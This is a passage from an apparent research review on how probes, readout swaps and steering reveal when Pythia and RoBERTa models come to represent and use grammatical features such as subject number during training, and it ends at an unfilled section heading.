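He and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's public checkpoints, all of those up to step 9,000 and twelve later ones. Their main test has 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", which combine 20 nouns, in the singular and the plural, with eight fixed phrases. At each checkpoint they took the last hidden state at the last word and measured three things:

- the accuracy of a linear (logistic) probe for the subject's number
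- the share of prompts for which the model's own readout scores the right verb above the wrong one
- the same share when a readout from another checkpoint replaces the model's own

The last measurement is a readout swap. For a state from checkpoint t and a readout from checkpoint s, the score difference is

h(t) · [w_are(s) − w_is(s)]

which isolates the middle term of the decomposition, because the state stays fixed. He and colleagues tried the readouts of all the intermediate checkpoints and reported the best one. They chose it after seeing the scores, so it is an upper limit on what any single one of those readouts could achieve.

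Each control deals with a different way of getting a misleading result.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same probe at step 0 | Number was already readable before training |
| Test nouns that are missing from the probe's training data | The probe memorised the number of "keys" |
| A probe on the words of the prompt, without the hidden state | The prompt's words are enough by themselves |
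| A probe on random numbers in place of the state | The classifier can fit any input of that size |
| Shuffled labels | The classifier can fit any labels |
| A borrowed readout rotated to match the model's own | The gain comes from how the readout is oriented |

The results for agreement are reassuring because at step 0, before any training, the probe scored only 60% in Pythia-6.9B and 45% in Pythia-1B, and probes with shuffled labels stayed below 56%. The step-0 baseline matters more for some of the other tasks. In a task that requires the model to identify which of two people receives an object, the probe was already 93% accurate in the untrained network, so an early gap there is weak evidence of learning.

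The controls do not rule out one shortcut. All eight phrases contain a singular noun, so the subject is plural exactly when the prompt contains any plural noun. A general feature for "there is a plural noun somewhere" would therefore let the probe succeed on new nouns, even if the model had not identified the subject. A second set of 2,000 prompts, such as "The judge by the street", includes both singular and plural second nouns but has a similar flaw. The subjects are always people, the singular second nouns are places and objects, and the plural ones are people, so the subject is singular exactly when the prompt contains a singular noun for a person. These probes show that enough information to work out the subject's number has reached the last word, but not that the model represents it as the subject's number.

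### The gap at step 512

In Pythia-6.9B, the logistic probe was near its maximum accuracy by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The table gives accuracy in percent from a wider comparison by He and colleagues, who used a simpler probe and got similar results.

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own choice, step 512 | Best borrowed readout, step 512 | Own choice, step 2,000 |
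|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, fixed phrases | 60 | 93 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 6.9B, varied attractors | 43 | 95 | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| 1B, fixed phrases | 45 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 1B, varied attractors | 53 | 98 | 48 | 48 | 93 |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60 | 63 | 48 | 48 | 90 |

The agreement results are consistent across both models. For pronouns, the probe and the output improved together, so probing does not automatically produce the gap seen for agreement.

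The gap was also short. By the next checkpoint, step 1,000, the models had begun to choose the right verb on these two kinds of prompt, and Pythia-1B was right on 80% of the fixed phrases. The models may have started doing this at any point in the 488 steps between the two checkpoints, and He et al. acknowledge that their checkpoints are too far apart to show when.

The model's 50% accuracy probably reflects the constant preference for the singular that Yao and colleagues found at the same step, rather than guessing. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed ten training runs of each Pythia model from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and separated their results by whether each noun was singular or plural. At first the models nearly always preferred "is", the more frequent verb. Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply for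 plural subjects with no second noun or with a plural one. It did not rise for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and it fell for singular subjects followed by a plural one. The models had started to match the verb to the nearest noun. They improved on every kind of prompt only later.

In the fixed phrases, the nearest noun is always singular, so a model that always predicts "is" and a model that follows the nearest noun both score exactly 50%. Which of these a model does affects how to interpret the gap. If it already predicts "are" after a plural noun, its readout can express number, but the subject's number is missing from the place the readout uses. Michaelov and Arnett's results suggest that some models were starting to do this by step 512, although Yao and colleagues still found a constant preference for the singular at that step. Number may also have already been affecting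 the scores without changing which verb scored higher.

None of the readouts borrowed from intermediate checkpoints improved Pythia's choices at step 512. If the readout were the only limitation, one from step 1,000 or 2,000 should have improved them, as it does in the invented example. The hidden state therefore also had to change before the output could show number. Pythia at step 512 resembles a network whose hidden state contains the subject's number along a direction that neither its own readout nor any of the later ones tested uses to choose the verb.

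A separate result for Pythia-410M suggests a similar delay but is harder to interpret. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, the selectivity of a number probe, averaged over the layers, rises most steeply around step 300, while accuracy on the agreement sentences of the BLiMP benchmark rises most steeply around step 1,400. But the probe and the output were tested on different sentences, and a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb already scored 84.7% on the probe's set. Every sentence in that set has attractors opposite in number to the subject, so the classifier could presumably infer a singular subject from a plural noun just before the verb. The probe rose clearly above this baseline, to 93%, only after about 1,000 steps, so the delay looks much shorter.

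### When the readout changes

He and colleagues also tracked how the readout itself changed. They fitted one dictionary of features to the readout rows of every word at all 32 checkpoints, the same idea behind the crosscoders Bayazit and colleagues trained on hidden states. They then combined six measures of change, such as how much each feature grows or shrinks and how far its direction turns, and looked for the period when all six were high.

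In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, this period ran from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. The overlap was tested against chance by shifting the six measures in time relative to one another. Overlaps as strong as the real one were rare in the two smaller models (p = 0.005) and less rare in the largest (p = 0.04). In OLMo-2 7B, the readout changed most between 1 and 3% of the way through the first training stage, but the overlap there could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The search used windows of a fixed width on a logarithmic scale, so the limits of the period are approximate.

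The models begin to express agreement during this window, which is consistent with the readout limiting expression, but many other things change at the same time. Swapping readouts on ordinary text gives more direct evidence. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, applying the step-1,000 readout to Pythia-1B's step-256 states, instead of the model's own readout from that step, lowered next-token prediction error by 1.50 nats. The same swap for step-512 states lowered it by 0.15 nats.

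Most of this gain came from languages other than English, which supplied only 2.3% of the predictions. For English text at step 256, the best borrowed readout lowered the error by 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73 nats. Since the agreement prompts are in English, the large average gain is weak evidence that a slow readout delays agreement.

### What the rotation control means

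In one case, replacing Pythia-1B's step-1,000 readout with its final readout raised agreement accuracy on the step-1,000 states from 80.0% to 92.5%. Those early states seem to have contained more usable information about number than the model's outputs showed.

But two checkpoints may organise their words in the same way and differ only in orientation, much as two copies of a map can lie at different angles on a table. He and colleagues therefore applied a method called orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which looks for the rotation (or reflection) R that makes

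‖W_final R − W_early‖

as small as possible, where W_final and W_early are the two readouts after subtracting their average rows. A rotation leaves every distance and angle between the rows unchanged. If the final readout did better because training had arranged the words better relative to one another, it should still do better after the rotation. Accuracy instead fell to 56.6%, well below what the model achieved with its own readout. Adjusting only the overall scale of the final readout, or the length of each row, left its accuracy at about 92%.

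The gain therefore depends on where the final readout points in the space of hidden states, and He and colleagues do not treat it as proof of a better-organised readout. Nor should it be dismissed as an artefact, because learning to express number may consist of turning the readout towards it. In the invented example, the later readout difference is (1, −1) and the early one is (0, −2). Rotating the later one to match the early one's direction gives (0, −1.41). The score difference for a plural subject in the early state becomes −0.71, so the model outputs "is" again, and the rotation has undone what the readout learned. One rotation cannot align all of the roughly 50,000 rows in a real readout, but it can still remove a change that many of them share. The swap shows that the final readout points towards number in the step-1,000 state, but not whether the readout improved or the whole coordinate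 system drifted.

### Eight features for one choice

He and colleagues rebuilt the final readout as a sum of features from their dictionary to find out which parts of it separate "are" from "is". On Pythia-1B's states at step 1,000, the rebuilt readout gave the right verb in 90.0% of cases. They used half of the prompts to pick the eight features that contributed most, then edited the readout on the other half.

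| Edit to the rebuilt readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Eight features removed | 48.7% |
| Only the eight features kept | 93.8% |
| Eight comparable random features removed | 93.1% |

Eight of the 24,576 features are thus enough to choose between "is" and "are", and without them accuracy is at chance. But every prompt has these same two possible answers, and the test doesn't cover other verbs. The eight features describe a single vector, the difference between the rows for "are" and "is".

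He and colleagues also tested the model more directly by removing the eight directions from the step-1,000 hidden states and letting the model's own readout choose the verb. Accuracy dropped from 78.1% to 50.0%, although the edit removed at most 1% of the state's length. So by step 1,000, the model's output depended on information along these directions in the last hidden state. The same procedure found no compact set of features for the task with two names, where removing eight features had little more effect than removing random ones.

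### Training with a faster readout

A swap changes the readout after training. To change how the readout develops during training, He and colleagues trained small Pythia-style models of 31 million parameters from the same starting weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate (how large a step training takes when adjusting it), which was a quarter of, equal to, or four times the normal rate.

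The task in this experiment concerned token frequency rather than syntax. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four classes by frequency, each covering about a quarter of the text. They used a probe to predict the next token's frequency class from the last hidden state, and compared the probe's accuracy with how often the model's top prediction fell into the correct class.

At steps 256 and 512, the probe's lead was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one. It had disappeared by step 1,024 at the normal and fast rates, and by step 2,048 at the slow rate. The readout swaps were consistent with this. With the slow readout, the states from step 256 gave much better predictions through the readout from step 512 than through their own, and this gain remained after the rotation. With the fast readout, every checkpoint's states gave the best predictions through their own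 readout.

This is good evidence that how fast the readout learns can change when available information appears in the output. It is stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing because the researchers changed only the readout's learning rate. However, the training signal reaches the hidden states through the readout, so they also developed differently, and the experiment doesn't isolate the readout's effect as a swap does. The researchers ran each setting once, and the readout made up about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Whether a faster readout would make a larger model express subject number sooner is untested.

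The effect was mostly on timing. At step 128, the fast-readout run had an error 1.20 nats lower than the normal run, but by the end all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other. Comparing early outputs could therefore make one model look much more capable than another when its readout has merely developed faster.

### Why the gap does not date use

He and colleagues show that, during training, a probe can predict the subject's number from a model's hidden states before the model produces its first correct verb. An onset measured on outputs therefore marks when the model expresses number, which depends on the readout as well as on everything before it. The delay does not establish that the model was already using number when the probe could first predict it.

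The probe reads the state after the last layer, at the last word. For number to be there at step 512, attention must have carried information from the subject to that position. That information may be only a by-product of computations that are useful elsewhere, or it may already affect the model's predictions of words other than the verb. The probe's results and the model's verb choices would be the same in both cases.

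Earlier layers could also have started using number before the gap opened. A layer might read the noun's number at the noun and use it to predict the next word, and a probe at the end of the prompt would not detect this. The gap can also persist after the model starts using number. In sentences such as "The author that admires the senators", the probe reached 100% in the finished Pythia-6.9B, but the model chose the right verb only 75% of the time. The probe may be reading the subject's number from "admires", which also marks it.

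Deciding between these possibilities requires changing the subject's number inside the network at step 512 and measuring the scores of many words, not just two. He et al. edited only the readout and the last hidden state. The closest evidence is from Yao et al., whose swaps at step 256 had almost no effect. But those swaps covered only attention heads that mattered later in training, so they could have missed an earlier route through other heads.

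## Does a direction that a probe can read also control the output at the same checkpoint?

Explaining the gap at step 512 would require both probing and editing the model at successive checkpoints. Several studies have done this, but their main tasks are not syntactic. They concern answers to template prompts, items paired with names in a list, and a choice between two people's names. These studies can show how decodability and use diverge during training, but they apply to agreement only by analogy and cannot show when models begin to use subject number.

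### Steering along the probe's direction

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. In each of four kinds of prompt, one word is the designated answer. The kinds differ in what might prevent the model from giving it, such as distracting words or a learned expectation that favours another answer. Xun took three measurements at every checkpoint:

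- how well a linear probe on one hidden state separates the two labels
- how well the model's own answer score separates them, where the answer score is the score of the designated word minus the highest score of any other word
- how much the answer score changes when the hidden state moves along the probe's direction

The first two are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a random example with one label scores higher than a random example with the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The third is a steering experiment. Xun added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state and compared the result with edits of the same length in random directions:

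z = (effect of the probe's direction − mean effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

A value between −2 and 2 means that the probe's direction had no more effect than a random one might. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 for every model at every checkpoint. The table shows the other two measurements for two of the models.

| Step | Answer score, 2.8B | Steering z, 2.8B | Answer score, 12B | Steering z, 12B |
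|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.534 | −2.68 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.517 | −2.48 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.519 | 0.00 | 0.632 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.621 | −0.91 | 0.561 | 2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.687 | 0.75 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.791 | 0.72 | 0.752 | 1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.857 | 0.45 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.968 | −0.56 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

The answer score improves over tens of thousands of steps, but steering has no clear effect even at the end. Across all six models, the steering effect is within the random range for 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before the direction that carries it can control the output, and that the delay doesn't shrink in larger models.

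### How much the null result shows

With 48 tests, about two z-scores would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 by chance. Five did, which would happen about 7% of the time if the tests were independent. The one positive result, for the 12B model at step 8,000, is therefore weak evidence that steering briefly worked, and Xun accepts that it may be noise. The four negative results are harder to dismiss because they all come from steps 1,000 and 2,000, where all twelve z-scores are negative. Pushing the state towards the answer seems to have moved the early models slightly away from it. This pattern is only visible in hindsight, and neighbouring checkpoints of one model are not independent. If the pattern is real, the direction affected the output early in training, but opposite to the way intended.

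Even the largest effect changed the answer score by only 0.016, which changes the odds between two words by 1.6%. In the 6.9B and 12B models, a typical random edit had a larger effect (0.029 and 0.033), so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of this size there. It is also hard to see how the 12B model reached a z-score of 2.49 with an effect smaller than its typical noise, unless the noise varied a lot between checkpoints or averaging over the four kinds of prompt removed much of it. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes that any comparison of checkpoints should state the smallest change it can resolve. Xun publishes the noise for each model size, and that noise limits the null result most in the models that matter most for the claim about scale.

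It is even less certain whether the label became readable before the direction controlled the output. The measurements begin at step 1,000, when the probe was already near its ceiling, so they cannot show when the label became readable. It may have been readable before training, as some properties are. The measurements also could not have shown readability coming second, because it was already near its maximum at the first checkpoint. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases in the analysis of order, but that analysis by definition includes only cases whose milestones occurred in the expected order.

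Xun set two hypotheses about onset before collecting the data, and both remained undecided. The first was that onset shifts with model size, but the 95% confidence interval for the estimated slope of 0.24 includes zero (−0.60 to 0.87). The second was that the milestones follow training time in a consistent direction, but only three of the six models had conclusive results. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 found effects in the same direction as the main results, but weaker.

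### A perfect probe direction that cannot steer

Xun explains the null result by saying that the hidden state encodes the label more and more strongly while the readout depends on it less and less. In the 12B model, the typical size of the state's component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. Xun divides the steering effect by this size and finds a ratio of about 0.1% at the end of training. But the ratio is not a proportion, because it divides a change in a word's score by a length in the hidden state. It also falls whenever the component grows, even if the edit has the same effect on the output.

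A probe's direction can also fail to steer a model's output even when that output depends on the label. Suppose the label y and a distracting feature d are independent, and each is +1 or −1. The hidden state is (h₁, h₂) = (y + d, d), and the model's answer score is h₁ + h₂.

| Label | Distractor | Hidden state | Probe: h₁ − h₂ | Answer score: h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 |
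| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | −1 | −3 |

The probe subtracts h₂ to cancel the distractor and is always right. The answer score only partly separates the labels, with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering along the probe's direction, (1, −1), raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so the answer score doesn't change at any steering strength. Yet changing the label from −1 to +1 with the distractor fixed always raises the score by 2. The invented network thus reproduces the main pattern in Xun's data, including the flat response to stronger edits, even though its output depends on the label throughout.

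Steering along the difference between the two class means, (2, 0), would reveal the dependence here. But that direction isn't reliably better in real models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares ways to steer a finished model's choice between conflicting instructions. A direction based on class means separated the cases best but scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of steering success, while the average of four probes scored 0.395.

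Later layers can also undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering with probe weights at a single layer, where the effect disappeared after a few more layers and behaviour didn't change. Steering over a range of layers did affect the output. Xun edited only one place, reasoning that this is the simplest test of whether a direction that works for reading a label also works for changing the output. The results are fair evidence that it often doesn't, but they don't establish that the models made no use of the label.

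### Repairing wrong answers about a list

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports much larger effects. The prompts pair several names with items, such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", followed by some distracting words and an unfinished sentence like "The task for lock is:". The model is correct if it gives the right item a higher score than every other candidate. This task is called binding because the model has to keep each item tied to its name.

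They trained a probe to predict the right item from the hidden state at the last word. When the model answered wrongly, they edited that state and ran the remaining layers:

h* = h + 0.5 ‖h‖ u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the state, and u is a unit vector, computed from the probe's weights, that points from the item the model chose towards a target item. In one version the target was the correct answer, supplied by the researchers. In another it was the probe's prediction. A third version used a random direction of the same length. The table gives the number of errors each version repaired.

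| Model | Step | Errors | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

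In Pythia-1.4B, the repair rate for edits towards the probe's answer rose from 1% to 19% to 64%, but this rise doesn't by itself show that the hidden state slowly gained control over the output. Such an edit can fail because the probe chooses the wrong target or because the model doesn't respond to an edit towards the right one. Edits towards the correct answer remove the first problem, and with them the repair rate had already reached 80% at step 8,000.

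When the probe's answer is correct, the two edits are identical. The difference between their repair rates must therefore come from the errors on which the probe is wrong:

difference in repair rates = share of errors where the probe is wrong × difference in repair rates on those errors

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so the share of errors on which the probe is wrong is at least the difference on the left. At step 8,000 that difference is (239 − 56) / 298, or 61%, so the probe gave the wrong target for at least 61% of the errors.

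Another set of trials with Pythia-1.4B allows a rough estimate of how the two factors changed. In those trials, the probe was right on 23% of the model's errors at both step 1,000 and step 8,000, and on 83% at the end. If the same rates applied to the steering trials, the probe's targets would have been no better at step 8,000 than at step 1,000, so the growth in repairs between those steps would have come mainly from the model's greater response to the edit. After step 8,000, the response to correct targets rose only from 80% to 89%, so most of the later growth would have come from better targets. Ravulapalli and Chadha are more cautious. They did not save the probe's target for each steering trial, and they chose the edited layer separately at each checkpoint. In Pythia-6.9B, the response to correct targets kept rising, from 13% to 46% to 87%.

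Counting only repaired errors also leaves out the correct answers that steering makes wrong. At step 8,000, steering every trial towards the probe's answer lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. Since it repaired 56 of 400 trials, it must have made roughly 60 of the 102 correct answers wrong. At the end of training, the same procedure raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

Ravulapalli and Chadha say that the effect of a successful repair is specific to the target but does not show that the unedited model uses the same direction. The probe's classes are the candidate answers themselves, so a strong push from "balance" towards "queue" may simply make the word "queue" more likely, without involving the pairing of names and items. An experiment on agreement would have the same problem if it edited the last hidden state towards "are". Editing number at the subject, several words before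 the verb, is less likely to raise the probability of "are" directly.

### How large the edits were

Xun's edit had length 1. Ravulapalli and Chadha's was half as long as the hidden state, which usually makes it far larger. For example, a state with 2,048 coordinates of typical size 0.5 has a length of about 23, so their edit would have a length of about 11. If the edit is perpendicular to the state, it turns the state by about 27 degrees.

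In the 12B model, Xun's edit was about 26 times the typical component along the probe's direction at step 1,000, but only about half of it at the end of training. Xun also tested other strengths and found no effect. Still, the two studies used different tasks, edit sizes and ways of building the direction, so their results don't contradict each other.

Even a large edit may have no effect early in training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already tested steering during training, although Xun believed nobody had. The study used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. For each emotion, the researchers took the differences between the hidden states for prompts about that emotion and for prompts about other emotions, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. In their main experiments,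 they added 40 times this direction in each of the ten highest layers. ChatGPT then rated how strongly the model's output expressed the emotion.

Steering a model called CrystalCoder toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger when prompted well before that. Sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later than anger and fear, and less reliably. Steering the models on multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. The early drop is a little like the early negative effects in Xun's data.

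This result also doesn't separate the quality of the extracted direction from the model's sensitivity to it. At early checkpoints the method extracted directions that were mostly noise, so the edits may have failed because they pointed the wrong way. The 68% mark is also specific to this procedure, because She and colleagues trained each checkpoint briefly on dialogues before testing it and used the steered output of the fully trained chat model as the standard for a score of 10.

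### A wrong answer with the label still in the scores

In both of the Pythia studies, the probe is often right when the model is wrong. It is tempting to infer that the information gets lost between the hidden state and the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the hidden state R be equal to Z, and let the model's scores for the two answers be

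S = (0, Z − 2)

| Correct label Z | Score of answer 0 | Score of answer 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the label is 1. A probe on the hidden state gets all of those cases right. The label can also be read from the scores, because the second score is −1 for one label and −2 for the other. This difference is too small to change which answer scores highest.

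Writing H for the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits, and Ẑ for the model's answer, the general rule is

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The model computes its scores from the hidden state and its answer from the scores, and neither step can add information about the label. In the example, the uncertainty about the label that remains is 0 given the hidden state, 0 given the scores and 1 given the answer. Comparing a probe with the model's answer measures the difference between the first and third values, but a claim that the readout discards information concerns only the first and second. The scores of the early Pythia models, which always preferred the singular verb, may also have contained information about the label that their answers lacked.

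The rule suggests training one classifier on the hidden state and another on the scores of the candidate answers. If the state classifier predicts the label better, the scores may have lost information. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia-1.4B with a new prompt template. On the model's errors at the end of training, the difference in prediction error was 0.007 in favour of the scores, with a 95% interval from −0.162 to 0.179, so they found no sign of a loss. This is weak evidence either way, because the classifiers had only 20 training examples per item and their accuracies of 14% (state) and 18% (scores) were about what random guessing among the six listed items would give.

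They also compared onsets in a separate experiment covering every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. The probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's reached only 61%. Despite this gap, they detected no delay between the probe's onset and the model's. The model's onset came about 1.15 times as many steps into training as the probe's, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.63, which includes 1 (no delay). The probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so its true onset could be earlier.

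### A state that hurts before it helps

Early in training, information may also affect the output in the wrong way. This happens in indirect object identification, the two-name task described earlier, where the model should choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John".

*Detection Without Suppression* reports that Pythia models prefer the repeated name for a period during training. In this period, a probe at the second "John" in Pythia-160M detects whether the name is a repetition with 99% accuracy, yet the model chooses the right name only 41% of the time. Most of the probe's accuracy does not come from training the model, because the same probe scores about 89% on the untrained network, where random attention presumably mixes some of the first "John" into the state at the second.

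*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a longer study of the same dip, tested what the state at the second mention does. The study replaced that state in layers 3 to 5 with the state from a matched prompt in which no name is repeated, or with a random vector of the same length. The table gives score(correct name) − score(repeated name) for Pythia-160M.

| State at the second mention | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
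|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.75 | 3.79 |
| From a prompt without repetition | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Random | 0.17 | −0.34 |

Destroying the state makes the model prefer the right name on average at step 2,000, but removes a strong, correct preference at the end of training. The random vector works as well as the matched state, so the effects come from what the edit destroys, not what it inserts. Similar edits at the other name, at the first mention of the repeated name and at the word after it also had effects, but none of those effects changed sign.

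At step 2,000, the model already used information about the repeated name, but in a way that worked against the right answer. Dahiya and Blondin traced much of this to 21 attention heads that copy a name to the output. When they changed only what these heads read at the first mention, from "John" to another name, the heads promoted that name instead. The attention head that later suppresses the repeated name was almost inactive at step 2,000. It gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention from the last word, compared with 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training.

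To test whether the missing suppression mattered, they copied this head's final weights into the model from step 2,000. The score difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85. Multiplying the original step-2,000 head's output by 16 raised the difference only to −0.54, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the later one. In the 410M and 1B models, copying in the weights of the corresponding head also reversed the average preference.

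The probe's direction affected the output differently from the state as a whole. Subtracting the direction that encodes the repetition of "John" lowered accuracy at step 2,000 from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. Random directions made little difference. This suggests that the repetition information was not causing the errors. The decodable direction did affect the output at that checkpoint, and it apparently helped a little, while other information at the same position did more harm. However, the effect is small, and the direction was fitted and tested on the same prompts.

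One direction may not be enough to control this choice even in a finished model. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines six trained models on the same task. At the second mention, a single direction based on the average difference between paired prompts predicted the answer about as well as a larger subspace but did not reliably control it. At the last word, reversing the answer took 7 to 21 directions, depending on the model.

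Dahiya and Blondin also trained small networks on an artificial task that may explain why harmful use comes first. In 90 to 98% of the examples, the answer was the last of three different symbols. In the rest, the third symbol repeated the first, and the answer was the middle one. All ten networks scored below chance on the rarer examples for part of training. In nine of them, changing the repeated symbol helped at first and hurt later. So a common rule that favours copying, with a rare exception, is enough to produce the pattern, but ordinary text may produce it for a different reason.

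The change of sign can occur without a dip in accuracy. In another task, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" with a number above 23. In all three Pythia models, replacing the state at "23" with one from a prompt with a different year improved the score at step 1,000 and reduced it at the end of training. The 410M model was already slightly better than chance at step 1,000, so an above-chance score does not show that the model was using this state correctly.

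For agreement, Dahiya and Blondin found no such reversal. They used prompts with an attractor and replaced the hidden state at the attractor with one from a matched prompt. This improved the preference for the correct verb by 0.020 at step 256 and by 0.022 at the end of training, so the attractor seems to have had a small harmful effect throughout. But they did not edit the subject, so we don't know whether the subject's number ever pushes the model toward the wrong verb. Their result is also hard to reconcile with Michaelov and Arnett's finding that small Pythia models go through a stage of matching the verb to the nearest noun, because replacing the attractor should help much more during that stage than later.

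## Does a model prefer a syntactic feature once it can represent it?

Ordinary English text seldom shows whether a verb should agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. Even if a model's hidden states contain the subject's grammatical number, the model may make the verb agree with the nearest noun, as small Pythia models seem to do for part of training.

A model can also rely on syntax in the sense of preferring a syntactic cue to a surface cue. Interventions on a fixed checkpoint test what the model uses to produce a given output. To test preference, researchers instead train the checkpoint further on new examples that a syntactic feature and a surface feature explain equally well, then check which feature guides the model's answers on new cases.

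### One training set, two rules

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, give a simple example. A researcher fine-tunes a model to label sentences with 1 or 0, using pairs like this one:

- "The big dog barked" has the label 1.
- "A dog barked" has the label 0.

In these labels, a 1 could mean either that the sentence contains an adjective or that it contains the word "the". The researcher then has the model label "A big dog barked". If the model outputs 1, it has adopted the adjective rule, and if it outputs 0, it has adopted the rule about "the".

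*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang et al., 2020) pairs four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks of this kind. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", as it does in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are eating mice purr". Both sentences contain an "-ing" verb, so the model has to identify the main one. The other linguistic features are whether the sentence contains an adjective, whether it contains an irregular past-tense verb, and whether it has the structure of "Sue is eager to sleep" or of "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features include the presence of "the", the length of the sentence and whether it is in title case.

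The linguistic bias score is the correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic rule's answers, computed only on test sentences where the two rules disagree. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. A model that follows the linguistic rule on 80% of the sentences in each class scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

### Learnable early, preferred late

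Warstadt and colleagues trained 12 versions of RoBERTa from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the released model, RoBERTa-base, which was trained on an estimated 30 billion words.

A preference between two features is only meaningful if the model can learn both, so every model was first fine-tuned on each feature alone. Most models scored close to the maximum, even after only 1 million words of pretraining, except on adjectives and the "eager" construction, which models learned well only with 100 million words or more.

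This control updates all the model's weights, so it tests whether the model can learn the feature from examples, not whether a linear probe could decode it from frozen hidden states. But fine-tuning cannot have supplied all the knowledge, because the test sentences came from different templates and, where particular words mattered, used different words. For example, a model can't learn that "wrote" is irregular just from seeing "slept" labeled as irregular.

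The ambiguous tasks gave very different results. In other versions of the tasks, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples contradicted the surface rule. The table shows the overall pattern across tasks.

| Pretraining text | Preference without counterexamples | Counterexamples needed to favour the linguistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | surface | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
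| 1 billion | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | mixed, often linguistic | few or none |

The preference for linguistic features thus appeared somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training text. That is at least ten times as much as the models needed to learn the slowest features and about a thousand times as much as they needed to learn the fastest. Even RoBERTa-base often followed the surface rule.

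The preference also depended on the competing cue. Most models chose the linguistic feature over sentence length even with no counterexamples in the training data, but they strongly favoured title case over the linguistic features. When title case competed with irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 training examples to adopt the linguistic rule, and the models trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

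Each amount of data was tested with separate models trained to completion, whereas a probe curve follows one model through a single run, so these amounts do not correspond to points on a probe curve. A model trained on only 1 million words reads them many times, while a checkpoint of a large run that has read 1 million words has usually seen each passage once. Model sizes were also chosen to suit the amount of data. The largest amount is represented by a single model whose training data included news and web text that the others lacked, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for its preference.

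A model can use syntax to predict words, and so favour grammatical sentences, long before it favours grammatical features when learning a new task. The preference for grammatical features appears only after about a billion words, but Warstadt and colleagues cite earlier work by van Schijndel and colleagues, who found that language models' sensitivity to grammatical errors grew most between 2 million and 10 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) argues that these ambiguous tasks do not really test whether a model has learned a particular construction.

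### Newer models and repeated runs

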